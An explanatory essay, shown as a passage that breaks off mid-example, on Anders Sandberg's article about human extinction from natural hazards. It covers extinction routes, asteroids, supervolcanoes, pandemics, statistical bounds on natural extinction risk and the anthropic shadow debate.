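# Anders Sandberg's "Human Extinction from Natural Hazard Events"

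## What does the article claim?

Human extinction is the death of every member of the human species. It would be an ordinary event in the history of life, since more than 99% of all species that ever existed have died out, as Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) note in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. Researchers divide its possible causes into natural risks, which come from outside human activity, such as asteroids and volcanoes, and anthropogenic (human-made) risks, which come from things people do, such as fighting a nuclear war or engineering a pathogen.

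*Human Extinction from Natural Hazard Events*, published in 2018 in the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Natural Hazard Science*, surveys the natural risks to human survival. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University, argues that natural hazards could cause human extinction, but that the chance in any one century is well under 1% and people themselves are probably the greater danger.

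Sandberg trained as a computer scientist in Stockholm. When the article appeared, he was working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre on large threats to humanity. The earlier publications he lists include a 2008 survey of global catastrophic risks and two papers from 2010, one on estimating low-probability, high-stakes risks and the other on how the need for living observers distorts the record of past disasters. Oxford shut the institute in 2024, as Al-Sibai (2025) recounts in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*. Sandberg is now at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. He was still there in September 2026, according to an episode of the Swedish podcast IT-säkerhetspodden, *Anders Sandberg om allt du behöver veta om AI 2026* (2026).

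Sandberg classes extinction as an existential risk, which he describes as a threat to the entire future of the species and any descendants it might have. The usual definition is a little wider and covers any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, including a collapse that some people survived but from which humanity never recovered. "Global catastrophe" is a looser term. A plague that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. Most of the disasters people fear are global catastrophes in this sense, and much of the difficulty of the subject is working out which of them could become existential.

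### Two routes to extinction

According to the article's summary, a hazard can cause extinction only if it is global and either destroys the species' ecological niche or harms enough individuals to push the population below a minimum viable size.

A niche is the set of conditions in which a species can feed itself and reproduce, including suitable temperatures, breathable air, water and food. If those conditions disappear everywhere, the species dies out, however large its population was. For humans this would take an extreme change, since clothing, shelter and farming let people live from the Arctic to the equator. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of 20 degrees of warming, which would make the planet largely uninhabitable through heat stress alone. Sandberg thinks environmental change radical enough to kill the species directly is unlikely.

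The other route to extinction is for the number of survivors to fall below the minimum viable population, the smallest number of people from which a population is likely to recover. Ordinary bad luck, such as a hard winter, a run of infertile couples or an outbreak of disease, would hardly affect a country of millions but can wipe out a group this small, and inbreeding weakens whoever is left. The threshold for humans is uncertain, and it must depend on the survivors' ages and skills and on whether they live near enough to one another to have children together.

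Reaching that threshold takes far more deaths than most people expect. A disaster that killed 99% of eight billion people would be far worse than any in recorded history, but it would still leave 80 million survivors, roughly the population of Germany. Each additional nine in the percentage killed, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, only divides the number of survivors by ten.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors out of 8 billion |
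| --- | --- |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.9% | 8 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.999% | 80,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

If humanity needed at least a few thousand survivors to recover, a disaster would have to kill all but about one person in a million to cause extinction. It would also have to do so nearly everywhere, because a single untouched island might hold enough people to rebuild the population.

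This arithmetic is only partly reassuring, because it counts the survivors at one moment. Eighty million people with a working climate have good prospects. But if the sky stays dark and crops keep failing for years, their numbers will keep falling, and the initial death toll will be a poor guide to the final one. The two routes can therefore combine, with one event killing most people at once and temporarily ruining the conditions that the rest need.

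A population can also shrink without a disaster. Sandberg notes that long-run fertility trends are highly uncertain and could lead to either overpopulation or demographic collapse, and he counts both as contributors to extinction risk. By a rough calculation, if women had 1.5 children each on average, when about 2.1 are needed to keep numbers steady, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before, and eight billion people would dwindle to 8,000 after some forty generations, or around 1,200 years. Nobody can forecast birth rates that far ahead, and people would have centuries to notice and respond. The more immediate worry is that a smaller or badly overcrowded population might be less able to survive another hazard, which fits Sandberg's word "contributors".

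### How people came to think of extinction

Sandberg observes that stories about the end of the world have been popular in most cultures. In many of these old stories, a god or a cosmic cycle ends the world for a reason, and often a new world or a last judgement follows. The modern idea of extinction is biological and involves no such purpose or sequel.

Sandberg traces that second idea to several scientific discoveries. Astronomers found that the heavens change and that rocks fall from them. Students of fossils found evidence of past catastrophes and extinct animals. Evolution made humans one species among others, and thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, implied that the Sun could not burn for ever. These findings made it possible to see *Homo sapiens* as vulnerable like any other species. Sandberg dates the process from the early modern period, though evolution and thermodynamics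 belong to the nineteenth century. Beard and Torres trace thoughts of human extinction by natural causes only to the later part of that century. The historian Thomas Moynihan devoted a book, *X-Risk*, to this slow change in thinking. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* summarises it as people coming to recognise that no law of nature or outside force guarantees their survival.

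The idea became a practical matter in the twentieth century, when nuclear weapons and environmental damage gave humanity the means to threaten itself, and governments could in principle do something about both. Sandberg says an interdisciplinary field of existential risk studies emerged near the end of that century. Beard and Torres date it later, to roughly the two decades before they wrote, and divide it into three waves. The first had its roots in transhumanism, the movement for enhancing human beings with technology. The second grew out of longtermism, an ethical view centred on the value of the far future. The third drew in disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. The two dates are close, and the difference may depend on whether a handful of early books and papers counts as a field.

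Much of this knowledge is recent, as Sandberg shows more clearly in a later set of lecture slides, *Global and existential risks*, where he groups threats by when people learned of them. People have known about war, famine, plague and volcanoes since ancient times, and learned of impacts, supernovas and ice ages in the scientific age. Supervolcanoes and geomagnetic storms are as natural and as old as the others, but were added to the list only in recent decades. These late additions are a reason to distrust any total reached by adding up the known hazards, since there is no sign that the list is complete.

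### The argument, step by step

Sandberg's *Human Extinction from Natural Hazard Events* begins by granting that three kinds of natural hazard could threaten the human species. They are astronomical hazards such as impacts and exploding stars, geophysical hazards such as supervolcanoes and shifts in climate, and pandemics. That claim leaves open how often any of them would do so.

Very different events threaten people in much the same way. Sandberg thinks the most likely path to extinction is a disturbance that cuts farm output over a long period, through loss of the ozone layer, low temperatures or lack of sunlight. Dust from an asteroid impact, for example, could starve people whom the impact itself did not harm. Sandberg's slides call this a "food cascade" and include nuclear war as a possible cause, so a rapid switch to alternative foods might reduce several dangers at once. The slides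 also rank pandemics as the dominant natural risk, but they count global catastrophes together with existential ones, whereas the article ranks paths to extinction. Pandemics can kill a great many people without coming near to killing everyone.

Sandberg argues that human activity plays a large part in both aggravating and mitigating systemic effects, in which several risk factors and events combine to raise vulnerability and eventual damage. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give two examples of aggravation: a government might mistake a minor asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate, and a disease that would once have stayed local can now spread by air travel. Mani, Erwin and Johnson, in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, go further and argue that the risks from large eruptions and impacts have grown along with the complexity of human societies. Such cases make natural and human-made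 risks harder to separate, since most of the deaths in the asteroid example would come from the nuclear retaliation.

Other writers are most likely to cite the article for its estimate of the overall risk from natural events. Judging from the natural extinction rates of other species, Sandberg puts this risk below 0.15% per century and adds that it is likely orders of magnitude smaller. The 0.15% figure is an upper bound, so quoting it as his best guess overstates the risk he has in mind. He also warns that humans are now unusually numerous and widespread, which makes the actual probability hard to estimate from the fate of other animals. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list both traits, along with a varied diet, among those associated with lower extinction risk. But there are few good comparisons for a population of billions that depends on farming and trade.

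Other researchers often state the risk per year, so it helps to be able to convert. Call the chance of extinction in any one year *p*. The chance of surviving that year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of surviving a hundred such years in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself a hundred times. The chance *P* of extinction at some point during the century is whatever remains:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

When *p* is tiny, the risk per century is almost exactly 100 × *p*. This approximation fails for large risks. A yearly chance of 1% gives 63% per century, not 100%, because a species can go extinct only once. Sandberg's ceiling of 0.15% per century is equivalent to about 0.0015% per year, or 1 in 67,000. One order of magnitude lower would be 1 in 670,000 per year, and two orders lower would be 1 in 6.7 million.

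Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write the same relation with an extinction rate μ, the chance per year that the species dies out. The chance of surviving *t* years is then *e*^(−μ*t*), and the century risk is 1 − *e*^(−100μ). Their limits, which they base on how long humans and their ancestors have already survived, can now be compared with Sandberg's.

| Upper limit on natural extinction risk | Per year | Per century |
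| --- | --- | --- |
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, near certain | 1 in 14,000 | about 0.7% |
| Sandberg | 1 in 67,000 | 0.15% |
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, modest confidence | 1 in 87,000 | about 0.11% |
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, from the whole genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | about 0.011% |

The conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year. Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, started from the same assumption and showed that the chance of survival then decays exponentially, before he turned to complications such as correlated risks. If the risk does vary, the formula still holds when μ is replaced by the average rate over the century. Small risks also add up over time. At the full 0.15% per century, the chance of extinction within 10,000 years would be about 14%.

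Sandberg thinks the danger from human activity is likely far greater than this low natural risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite his article, together with a 2013 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for the view that the great majority of human extinction risk is human-made. They call that view a hypothesis and offer their own limits on natural risk as an indirect and partial test of it, since the lower the natural risk, the larger the relative share that falls to human causes. The test is partial because the human risk still has to be estimated separately. The citation is not an outsider's endorsement, because Ord worked at Sandberg's institute and Snyder-Beattie had written with Sandberg.

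The article ends by considering how to protect humanity. Many of the hazards are currently impossible to prevent or even predict, so Sandberg looks to resilience, the capacity to come through a disaster and recover, which might include refuges where a group could survive and rebuild. He judges that the world puts far too little effort into such protection, partly for economic reasons. Safety from extinction is a global public good. A country that paid to deflect an asteroid would save every other country as well, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Most of the people who would benefit do not exist yet and can neither vote nor contribute. Sandberg also cites cognitive biases, which may matter here because people tend to judge a danger by the examples they remember, and they have no memory of a human extinction.

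Sandberg calls the arguments for doing more about natural extinction risks strong and the effort morally imperative. That claim can hold even if the probability of extinction is very small. If the risk were 0.015% per century, one tenth of his upper bound, the expected loss among eight billion people would be 1.2 million lives, not counting people who might have lived afterwards.

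## Which natural hazards could kill everyone, and how?

Sandberg thinks the most likely route to extinction is a long collapse in farm output. This route usually starts in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Rain washes dust and smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but it does not reach the stratosphere, so fine particles can stay there for months or years while winds spread them around the globe.

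Volcanoes are the best-studied case. Mani and colleagues explain that sulphur gas from a large eruption mixes with water high in the atmosphere and forms droplets of sulphuric acid. The droplets reflect sunlight back into space and absorb heat, warming the upper air and cooling the air near the ground. Baum (2022) notes in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that volcanic ash matters less, because it mostly stays below the stratosphere and falls within days. A cooler surface also gives off less water vapour, so less rain falls. Crops can then face frost, a shorter growing season and drought in the same year.

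The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia released about 30 million tonnes of sulphur. Europe was 1 to 2°C colder than normal the following summer, and the next two summers were also cool. Harvests failed and people starved, but humanity was in no danger of extinction. People can get through one bad year on stored grain and livestock. After several bad years, the stores are empty, farmers have eaten their seed and breeding animals, and countries with any food left stop exporting it.

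Even that would probably leave survivors. One percent of the world's present food production could still feed about 80 million people, if it reached them. To cause extinction, a famine would have to cut food supplies to almost nothing, nearly everywhere, for longer than any group could survive.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected published estimates of how often each hazard strikes. The last column below converts their intervals into the chance that the event happens in a given century. The chance that it kills everyone is smaller, in most rows probably much smaller.

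| Event | Average interval | Chance per century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroid at least 1 km wide | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km wide | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
| Eruption of 1,000 cubic km, newer estimate | 17,000 years | 1 in 170 |
| Eruption of 1,000 cubic km, older estimate | 1.1 million years | 1 in 11,000 |
| Flood basalt | 32 million years | 1 in 320,000 |
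| Nearby supernova | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million |
| Gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Vacuum collapse | over 1 billion years | below 1 in 10 million |

### Asteroids and comets

A large impact throws dust and sulphur compounds into the stratosphere. According to Baum, it can also start fires around the world and damage the ozone layer. Plants then get less light, warmth and rain. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that impacts big enough to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once every 15 million years.

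In *Human Extinction from Natural Hazard Events*, Sandberg describes the return time of extinction-level impacts as reasonably well characterised and on the order of millions of years. Published figures for a 5 km asteroid still differ by a factor of five. The table gives 6 million years, from a 1994 paper, while Mani and colleagues give 30 million, adapted from NASA figures. They give 100 million years for a 10 km object, the size they associate with mass extinction, so on their numbers "millions of years" is too short by about a factor of ten.

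Baum describes the human consequences of large impacts as little studied and deeply uncertain. The impact in Mexico 66 million years ago killed all the dinosaurs except the birds, but small mammals survived without tools or food stores. Humans have both, though they also need far more food than small mammals do.

The intervals are averages over geological time, and astronomers can estimate the current risk better by looking for the objects themselves. Mani and colleagues report that by 2010 astronomers had found more than 90% of the near-Earth objects over 1 km wide. None of the objects known when Baum wrote was on course to hit the Earth. If the undiscovered tenth are no more likely to hit than average, the chance of a 1 km impact this century falls from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 50,000. It should fall further for 5 km asteroids, which are easier to see. Comets from the outer solar system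 are an exception, because surveys can't list them in advance and they can arrive with little warning.

Surveys miss some smaller objects. In July 2019 an asteroid about 100 metres wide passed within 70,000 km of the Earth, and astronomers noticed it only a day earlier. An object that size could devastate a region, but it could not darken the sky worldwide.

### Supervolcanoes and flood basalts

The two estimates of how often eruptions of 1,000 cubic km occur differ about 65-fold. Such eruptions are almost thirty times as frequent as 1 km impacts if the shorter interval is right, and about half as frequent if the longer one is.

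The shorter interval comes from Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*. They defined a super-eruption as one that ejects at least a trillion tonnes of material, magnitude 8 on a scale where each whole step means ten times the mass. They started with a database of 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years. Many older eruptions were missing from it, and volcanologists had often rounded magnitudes to whole numbers, which distorts the count in each size class.

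To work around gaps in the eruption record, Rougier and colleagues counted smaller eruptions mostly over the past 2,000 years, when the record looks complete, and used the full 100,000 years only for the largest. They fitted a smooth curve relating size to frequency, which gives one super-eruption every 17,000 years, with a 95% range of 5,200 to 48,000 years.

The longer interval comes from a 2004 compilation of 42 super-eruptions over 36 million years. Rougier and colleagues point out that erosion and mountain-building destroy or hide many deposits over so long a period, so a simple count makes eruptions look too rare. They also point out that the period includes two bursts of unusually intense volcanism, which would have the opposite effect.

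Part of the 65-fold gap may come from how Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite the compilation. The figure of 1.1 million years is above the range of 45,000 to 714,000 years that Rougier and colleagues attribute to the compilation, and above the roughly 860,000 years you get by dividing 36 million years by 42 eruptions. The low end of this older range also overlaps slightly with the high end of the new one.

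Counting recent eruptions also supports the shorter interval. Baum lists four eruptions at or above the threshold in the past 100,000 years: Toba in Indonesia, Ōruanui in New Zealand, Aira in Japan and Atitlán in Guatemala. That is an average of one every 25,000 years. If the average interval were 1.1 million years and the rate were steady, the chance of four or more in 100,000 years would be less than 1 in 300,000.

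The steady rate has some independent support. In *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years* (2023), Wolff, Burke and colleagues counted volcanic sulphate layers in an Antarctic ice core and found a roughly constant rate of large eruptions. The smooth curve is more doubtful. In *Recurrence rates of large explosive volcanic eruptions* (2010), Deligne, Coles and Sparks found that a model built on smaller eruptions gave results beyond magnitude 8 that conflicted with the geology. They suspected that the biggest eruptions work by a different mechanism. Rougier and colleagues, who include Sparks, accept that if so, it would be inappropriate to estimate the rate of super-eruptions from small ones.

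If super-eruptions happen once every 17,000 years on average, humans have survived about a dozen of them in the past 200,000 years. Unless our ancestors were very lucky, an ordinary super-eruption does not come close to killing everyone.

An eruption's cooling effect depends more on how much sulphur it releases than on how much rock it ejects. Tambora and the 1257 eruption of Rinjani, also in Indonesia, were both about magnitude 7, yet Wolff and colleagues list estimates of 56 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide for Tambora and 119 million for Rinjani. The largest sulphate deposit in their 200,000-year core is only about four times Rinjani's, although Toba, which ejected roughly a hundred times as much material as Rinjani, erupted during that period. A single core is a poor measure of any one eruption because the amount of sulphate that settles varies greatly from place to place.

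Climate models disagree widely about how much a super-eruption would cool the planet. Baum cites one simulation of Toba that cooled the globe by 8 to 17°C and another that cooled the inhabited parts of Africa by less than 4°C. McGraw (2024) traced much of this disagreement to the size of the sulphate droplets, which left no physical record. Bigger droplets fall sooner and reflect less sunlight for their weight, so if a huge eruption makes bigger droplets, it partly limits its own cooling. State of the Planet (2024), a Columbia University news site, reported that super-eruptions may cool the planet little more than the largest modern eruptions do. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo, in the Philippines, lowered global temperatures by about half a degree Celsius over two years.

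Raiter, McGraw and Polvani (2025) simulated steadily larger injections of sulphur. Cooling stopped growing above 40 million tonnes, not much more than Tambora released. Rainfall kept declining up to 160 million tonnes, the largest amount they simulated, so drought may threaten harvests more than cold does after the largest eruptions. However, Mattin, Barker and colleagues (2026) combined Antarctic ice cores with climate simulations and concluded that the Ōruanui super-eruption, about 25,300 years ago, probably caused substantial but brief global cooling.

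Flood basalts are rarer eruptions in which lava pours out of long cracks in the ground, on and off, for hundreds of thousands of years. Mani and colleagues link the Siberian flood basalts to the mass extinction 251 million years ago, through rapid cooling and then 4 to 6°C of warming, along with oxygen-poor oceans and acid rain. A repeat would threaten people mainly by ruining the conditions they live in. This would probably happen over many generations, which would give people time to move and adapt, although the damage would be global.

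### Did Toba nearly end the species?

Sandberg writes in his 2022 lecture slides that the Toba eruption "nearly wiped out" *Homo sapiens* about 75,000 years ago. The idea became popular in the 1990s, when some researchers linked the eruption to a genetic bottleneck, a sharp fall in population that leaves later generations with little genetic variety.

Most of the evidence since then suggests that the Toba eruption did not nearly wipe out humanity. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite African climate records with no sign of a severe volcanic winter and archaeological finds showing that people in South Africa thrived both before and after the eruption. They give most weight to the genetics of the great apes. A winter that nearly killed off humans should have harmed other apes too, yet most show no population bottleneck from that time. The possible exceptions are eastern chimpanzees and the orangutans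 of Sumatra, the island where Toba erupted.

Evidence from southern India is similar. The Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology's *New Study Challenges ‘Volcanic Winter’ Theory After Ancient Toba Eruption* (2025) describes work led by Gopesh Jha at the archaeological site of Jwalapuram. Jha's team found signs of regional warming after the eruption instead of severe cooling.

This evidence doesn't rule out a few terrible years after Toba. The African climate records are averages over decades, so a three-year winter would not show up clearly, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that the population might have crashed and quickly recovered. But Sandberg's slide presents as fact a hypothesis that the evidence no longer favours. Without Toba as a near miss, the case that a super-eruption could end the species rests mostly on climate models that disagree with each other.

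### Exploding stars

A supernova is the explosion of a star. A gamma-ray burst is a narrow, extremely intense beam of radiation that can form when a massive star collapses or two dead stars merge. Either could harm life on Earth from a great distance by destroying ozone. The radiation splits nitrogen molecules in the upper atmosphere, and the nitrogen combines with oxygen to form compounds that break ozone down. More of the Sun's ultraviolet light then reaches the ground, where it damages crops and the plankton at the base of ocean food chains. People could shelter indoors, but they would have no way to shelter most of their crops.

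Such events are very rare. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put gamma-ray bursts at one in 170 million years. Baum cites the same 2004 study but gives an annual chance of 3 in a billion, or one in about 330 million years. That study suggested that a burst set off the mass extinction of 444 million years ago, which Mani and colleagues attribute to a rapid ice age. Both explanations could be right if the burst started the cooling.

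Some researchers have proposed that solar "superflares", far stronger than any flare on record, could strip away ozone and cause mass extinctions about every 20 million years. Baum notes that others doubt whether the Sun can produce them.

### Climate change and pandemics

The climate also changes without any eruption or impact. Sandberg worries about runs of unusually cold or hot years that damage farming enough to threaten the species. Ice ages also come and go in cycles of about 100,000 years. Baum points out that humans have lived through only two such cycles and that civilisation has never faced one, so he finds past survival only slightly reassuring. That seems right for civilisation but too pessimistic for the species, which spent most of its existence hunting and gathering in ice-age climates. Baum also cites projections that greenhouse gases will delay the next ice age by 30,000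 to 500,000 years.

A pandemic can kill people without damaging crops. Sandberg accepts that one could cause extinction, but notes that past pandemics killed only a fraction of humanity. Baum cites an estimate that there is a 1.6% chance each year of a pandemic that kills at least 0.1% of the world's population. COVID-19 passed that threshold, killing an estimated 12.7 million people, or about 0.16%, by January 2022.

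It would be hard for a natural disease to cause human extinction. It would have to reach islands and forest communities that have little contact with outsiders, and kill almost everyone it infected. Germs that kill quickly often run out of people to infect, and immune systems vary enough that some people usually survive. But Baum cautions that a disease could have wiped out an isolated band in prehistory without leaving a trace, and the same disease could now spread by air travel. He also suggests that a pandemic might do its worst damage indirectly, by keeping so many people from work that food supplies broke down.

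### Vacuum decay and strange matter

Two hazards on Sandberg's list come from theoretical physics, and nobody has observed either. Vacuum decay could happen if empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state. A bubble of lower-energy space might then form and expand at almost the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. Strange matter is a hypothetical substance made partly of strange quarks, particles that ordinary atoms lack. If it were stable, a lump of it might convert normal matter it touched into more strange matter.

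Vacuum decay would leave no survivors and give no warning, so its extinction risk depends only on how likely it is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) as showing that it happens less than once in a billion years.

### How hazards combine

Solar storms illustrate the role Sandberg gives to human activity, because the harm they do depends on the society they hit. A storm in 1859 disrupted the telegraph. Stronger storms in 660 BCE, 775 and 994 did no recorded damage, because there were no electrical systems. A storm that strong today could bring down power grids, and with them water, fuel and food supplies.

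The same storms can cause military false alarms. In 1967 a storm interfered with an American missile-warning system in Alaska, and US forces suspected the Soviet Union of jamming it before an attack. Baum also counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when a small asteroid or meteor exploded and armed forces reacted in some way.

Future technology could create new combinations of disasters. Some scientists have proposed cooling the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. Baum warns that if a pandemic or a solar storm stopped the spraying, temperatures would climb quickly while people were struggling with the first disaster.

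A volcano's location can matter as much as the size of its eruption. Mani and colleagues describe seven regions, including the Strait of Malacca and Taiwan, where shipping lanes, cables and factories are concentrated near volcanoes. Even a modest eruption in one of these regions could disrupt trade worldwide. That disruption would fall far short of causing extinction, but it would leave everyone less able to cope with later disasters.

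Human systems can also reduce the harm. Observers can detect some solar storms before they reach the Earth, which gives grid operators time to shut down safely. Trade could help relieve a famine. In simulations of a Toba-sized eruption today, southern Africa and India escape the worst of the cold and drought, according to Mani and colleagues. Getting their harvests to other countries would depend on working ports, enough fuel and governments willing to export.

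## How can the chance of an unprecedented extinction be estimated?

Humans have never gone extinct, so researchers can't estimate the risk by counting past cases. They have two main alternatives. They can list the hazards, multiply the frequency of each by the chance that it would kill everyone, and add up the results. Or they can estimate directly how high the total risk could be, given that humans are still alive.

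Adding up hazards is difficult because nobody can measure the chance that each one would kill everyone. Suppose a 5 km asteroid arrives once in 6 million years. If one such impact in ten would cause extinction, these asteroids add 1 in 60 million to the yearly risk. If only one in a thousand would, they add 1 in 6 billion. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, attributes the subject's deep uncertainty to the lack of precedent. The list of hazards is probably also incomplete.

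Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid both problems by starting from how long humans have survived. Our ancestors lived through 200,000 years of natural hazards, including any that scientists have yet to discover, so their survival puts a limit on the total risk.

### What 200,000 years of survival can show

In his post on survivorship curves, Sandberg writes the extinction rate μ in the survival formula *e*^(−μ*t*) as the product of λ, the rate at which disasters happen, and *p*, the chance that a disaster is big enough to kill everyone. The chance of survival is then *e*^(−*p*λ*t*). Because this depends only on the product of *p* and λ, a disaster that strikes every thousand years and is fatal one time in a thousand gives the same curve as one that strikes every million years and is always fatal. The survival record can therefore put a limit on estimates of the total risk even when nothing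 is known about the separate hazards.

If the extinction rate were 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be *e*^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million. At 1 in a million it would be 82%, and at 1 in 10 million it would be 98%. Our survival is therefore very strong evidence against the highest rate, but it barely helps to choose between the two lower ones, so it can't show how low the true rate is.

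To turn this into a limit, someone has to decide how much luck is too much to believe. If *L* is the smallest chance of survival they will accept, the highest rate they can accept is

μ = ln(1/*L*) / *t*

For *L* = 1 in 10, the logarithm is 2.3, and dividing it by 200,000 years gives a limit of 1 in 87,000 per year. For *L* = 1 in a million, the logarithm is 13.8 and the limit is 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tried earlier starting points for the human record.

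| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly limit if *L* is 1 in 10 | Yearly limit if *L* is 1 in a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 145,000 |

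The last row needs the most caution because it assumes that our species faces the same risk as the whole line of its ancestors and relatives. A genus survives as long as any of its species does, so the extinctions of *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* do not count as extinctions of the genus. A single species with no close relatives left may be more likely to go extinct.

These limits do not directly give the probability of a given rate, which also depends on what a person believed beforehand, as Thomas (2024) points out in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Someone who began by treating all rates as equally likely would now be 90% sure that the true rate is below 1 in 87,000 per year, but someone who had strong reasons to expect a high rate could still believe in one. The limits also apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen since prehistory.

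### Where does 0.15% come from?

The published summary of *Human Extinction from Natural Hazard Events* attributes the limit of 0.15% per century to the extinction rates of other species. Biologists usually give these rates as extinctions per million species-years. A rate of 1 means that one species in a million is expected to die out each year. Sandberg's limit is about 15 in these units.

The rates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected for mammals are much lower. The highest, a median from the fossil record, is 1.8, or 0.018% per century, about an eighth of Sandberg's limit. Another fossil estimate, for mammals over the past 66 million years, is 0.4, or 0.004% per century. Estimates from family trees that biologists reconstruct with DNA are 0.22 to 0.36 for primates and 0.023 for mammals as a whole, though other researchers have criticised that method.

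Our closest relatives survived for less time than most mammal species. The median hominin species (one on the human branch of the apes) spans 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for missing fossils. That is equivalent to an extinction risk of roughly 0.01% per century. Competition from our own ancestors may have driven some of these species extinct, which would make the natural rate a little lower.

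All these estimates are below 0.15%, so they support Sandberg's limit, and the lower ones fit his remark that the true risk is probably orders of magnitude smaller. But they do not explain why he chose that number, since basing it on a typical mammal species would have given a figure at least eight times lower.

The survival record does give 0.15% per century if the limit is set, as statisticians often do, at the rate that would have left only a 5% chance of the observed result. For 200,000 years of survival, that rate is ln 20 / 200,000, or 1.5 in 100,000 per year. The match with Sandberg's figure may be a coincidence, since he could have started from unusually short-lived species or added a wide margin for safety instead.

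It matters whether an estimate comes from the extinction rates of other species or from humanity's survival record, because the two can mislead in different ways. Other species' rates are useful only if humans resemble those species. The survival record is about humans themselves, but people can study it only because their ancestors survived, which can bias the estimate.

The history of mass extinctions offers a separate check. Five major ones have happened in the past 541 million years, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues count another 13 smaller ones. Together, that averages one every 30 million years, or about a 1 in 300,000 chance per century. The count includes events with unknown causes, which a list of hazards would miss. However, species often die out without a mass extinction, so this rate covers only part of the risk.

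### The anthropic shadow

Sandberg helped develop the best-known objection to estimating extinction risk from the past. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that if a catastrophe had killed all our ancestors, nobody would be here to find its traces. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could have observed for this reason. They concluded that estimates from the historical record are too low for the deadliest events.

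The simplest model in "Human Extinction from Natural Hazard Events" comes from Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*. It covers one stretch of time, such as a million years, in which one catastrophe might happen. *P* is the chance that the catastrophe happens, and *Q* is the chance that humans survive if it does.

Among 1,000 hypothetical planets like the Earth, with *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1, the catastrophe strikes 500 and leaves survivors on 50 of them. With the 500 untouched planets, that makes 550 that still have people. Only 50 of those 550, or 1 in 11, have a catastrophe in their past, so the frequency their inhabitants find understates the true chance of 1 in 2 by a factor of 5.5.

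The same reasoning works for any values. The chance that survivors have a catastrophe in their past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

because *PQ* is the chance of a catastrophe that leaves survivors, and 1 − *P* is the chance of no catastrophe at all. Dividing the true chance *P* by this gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter:

η = (1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

With the numbers above, η is 0.55 / 0.1, or 5.5. It is larger for rarer events and approaches 10 as *P* falls towards zero. It also grows without limit as *Q* falls towards zero. Ćirković and colleagues inferred that the past gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

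They expected the bias to affect hazards that could have destroyed our ancestors, that occur at an uncertain rate, and that scientists study mainly through traces on the Earth. Supervolcanoes fit this description best. Asteroids and exploding stars fit it less well because astronomers can count asteroids directly and find evidence about exploding stars in other galaxies. The Moon also has a long record of impacts, but most of its large craters date from an unusual bombardment about 4 billion years ago, and scientists could not precisely date enough of the others.

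Ćirković and colleagues plotted the known craters on Earth by size and age, and found almost no large, recent ones. They took this as a possible sign of the anthropic shadow. But large impacts are rare, so a short recent period would contain few of them even without bias.

### Survival is also evidence

Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the 5.5 but argues that scientists need to infer the true chance of a catastrophe from what they have found. The arithmetic instead assumes a true chance of 1 in 2 and calculates how few catastrophes survivors would find. Scientists must also take into account that humans survived, which would be unlikely if deadly catastrophes were common.

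Thomas compares two ways of studying the Mediterranean diet. If a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who follow it, their never having had a fatal heart attack is no evidence about the diet's effects, because anyone who had would not be in the group. If the researcher instead picked ten people when they were young and all of them reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Believers in the anthropic shadow treat human survival like the first study. Thomas thinks it is closer to the second, because nobody chose the Earth for having survived.

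A longer example shows how the two effects cancel. Suppose history divides into ten periods, humans have a 1 in 10 chance of surviving each catastrophe, and they have survived one. The observed frequency is 0.10 per period. If we take survival for granted, the rate that best fits the record is 0.53, because at that rate survivors would typically find only one catastrophe in ten periods.

| | True rate 0.10 | True rate 0.53 |
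| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of surviving all ten periods | 39% | 0.16% |
| Chance that survivors find exactly one catastrophe | 9.9% | 39% |
| Chance of both | 3.9% | 0.063% |

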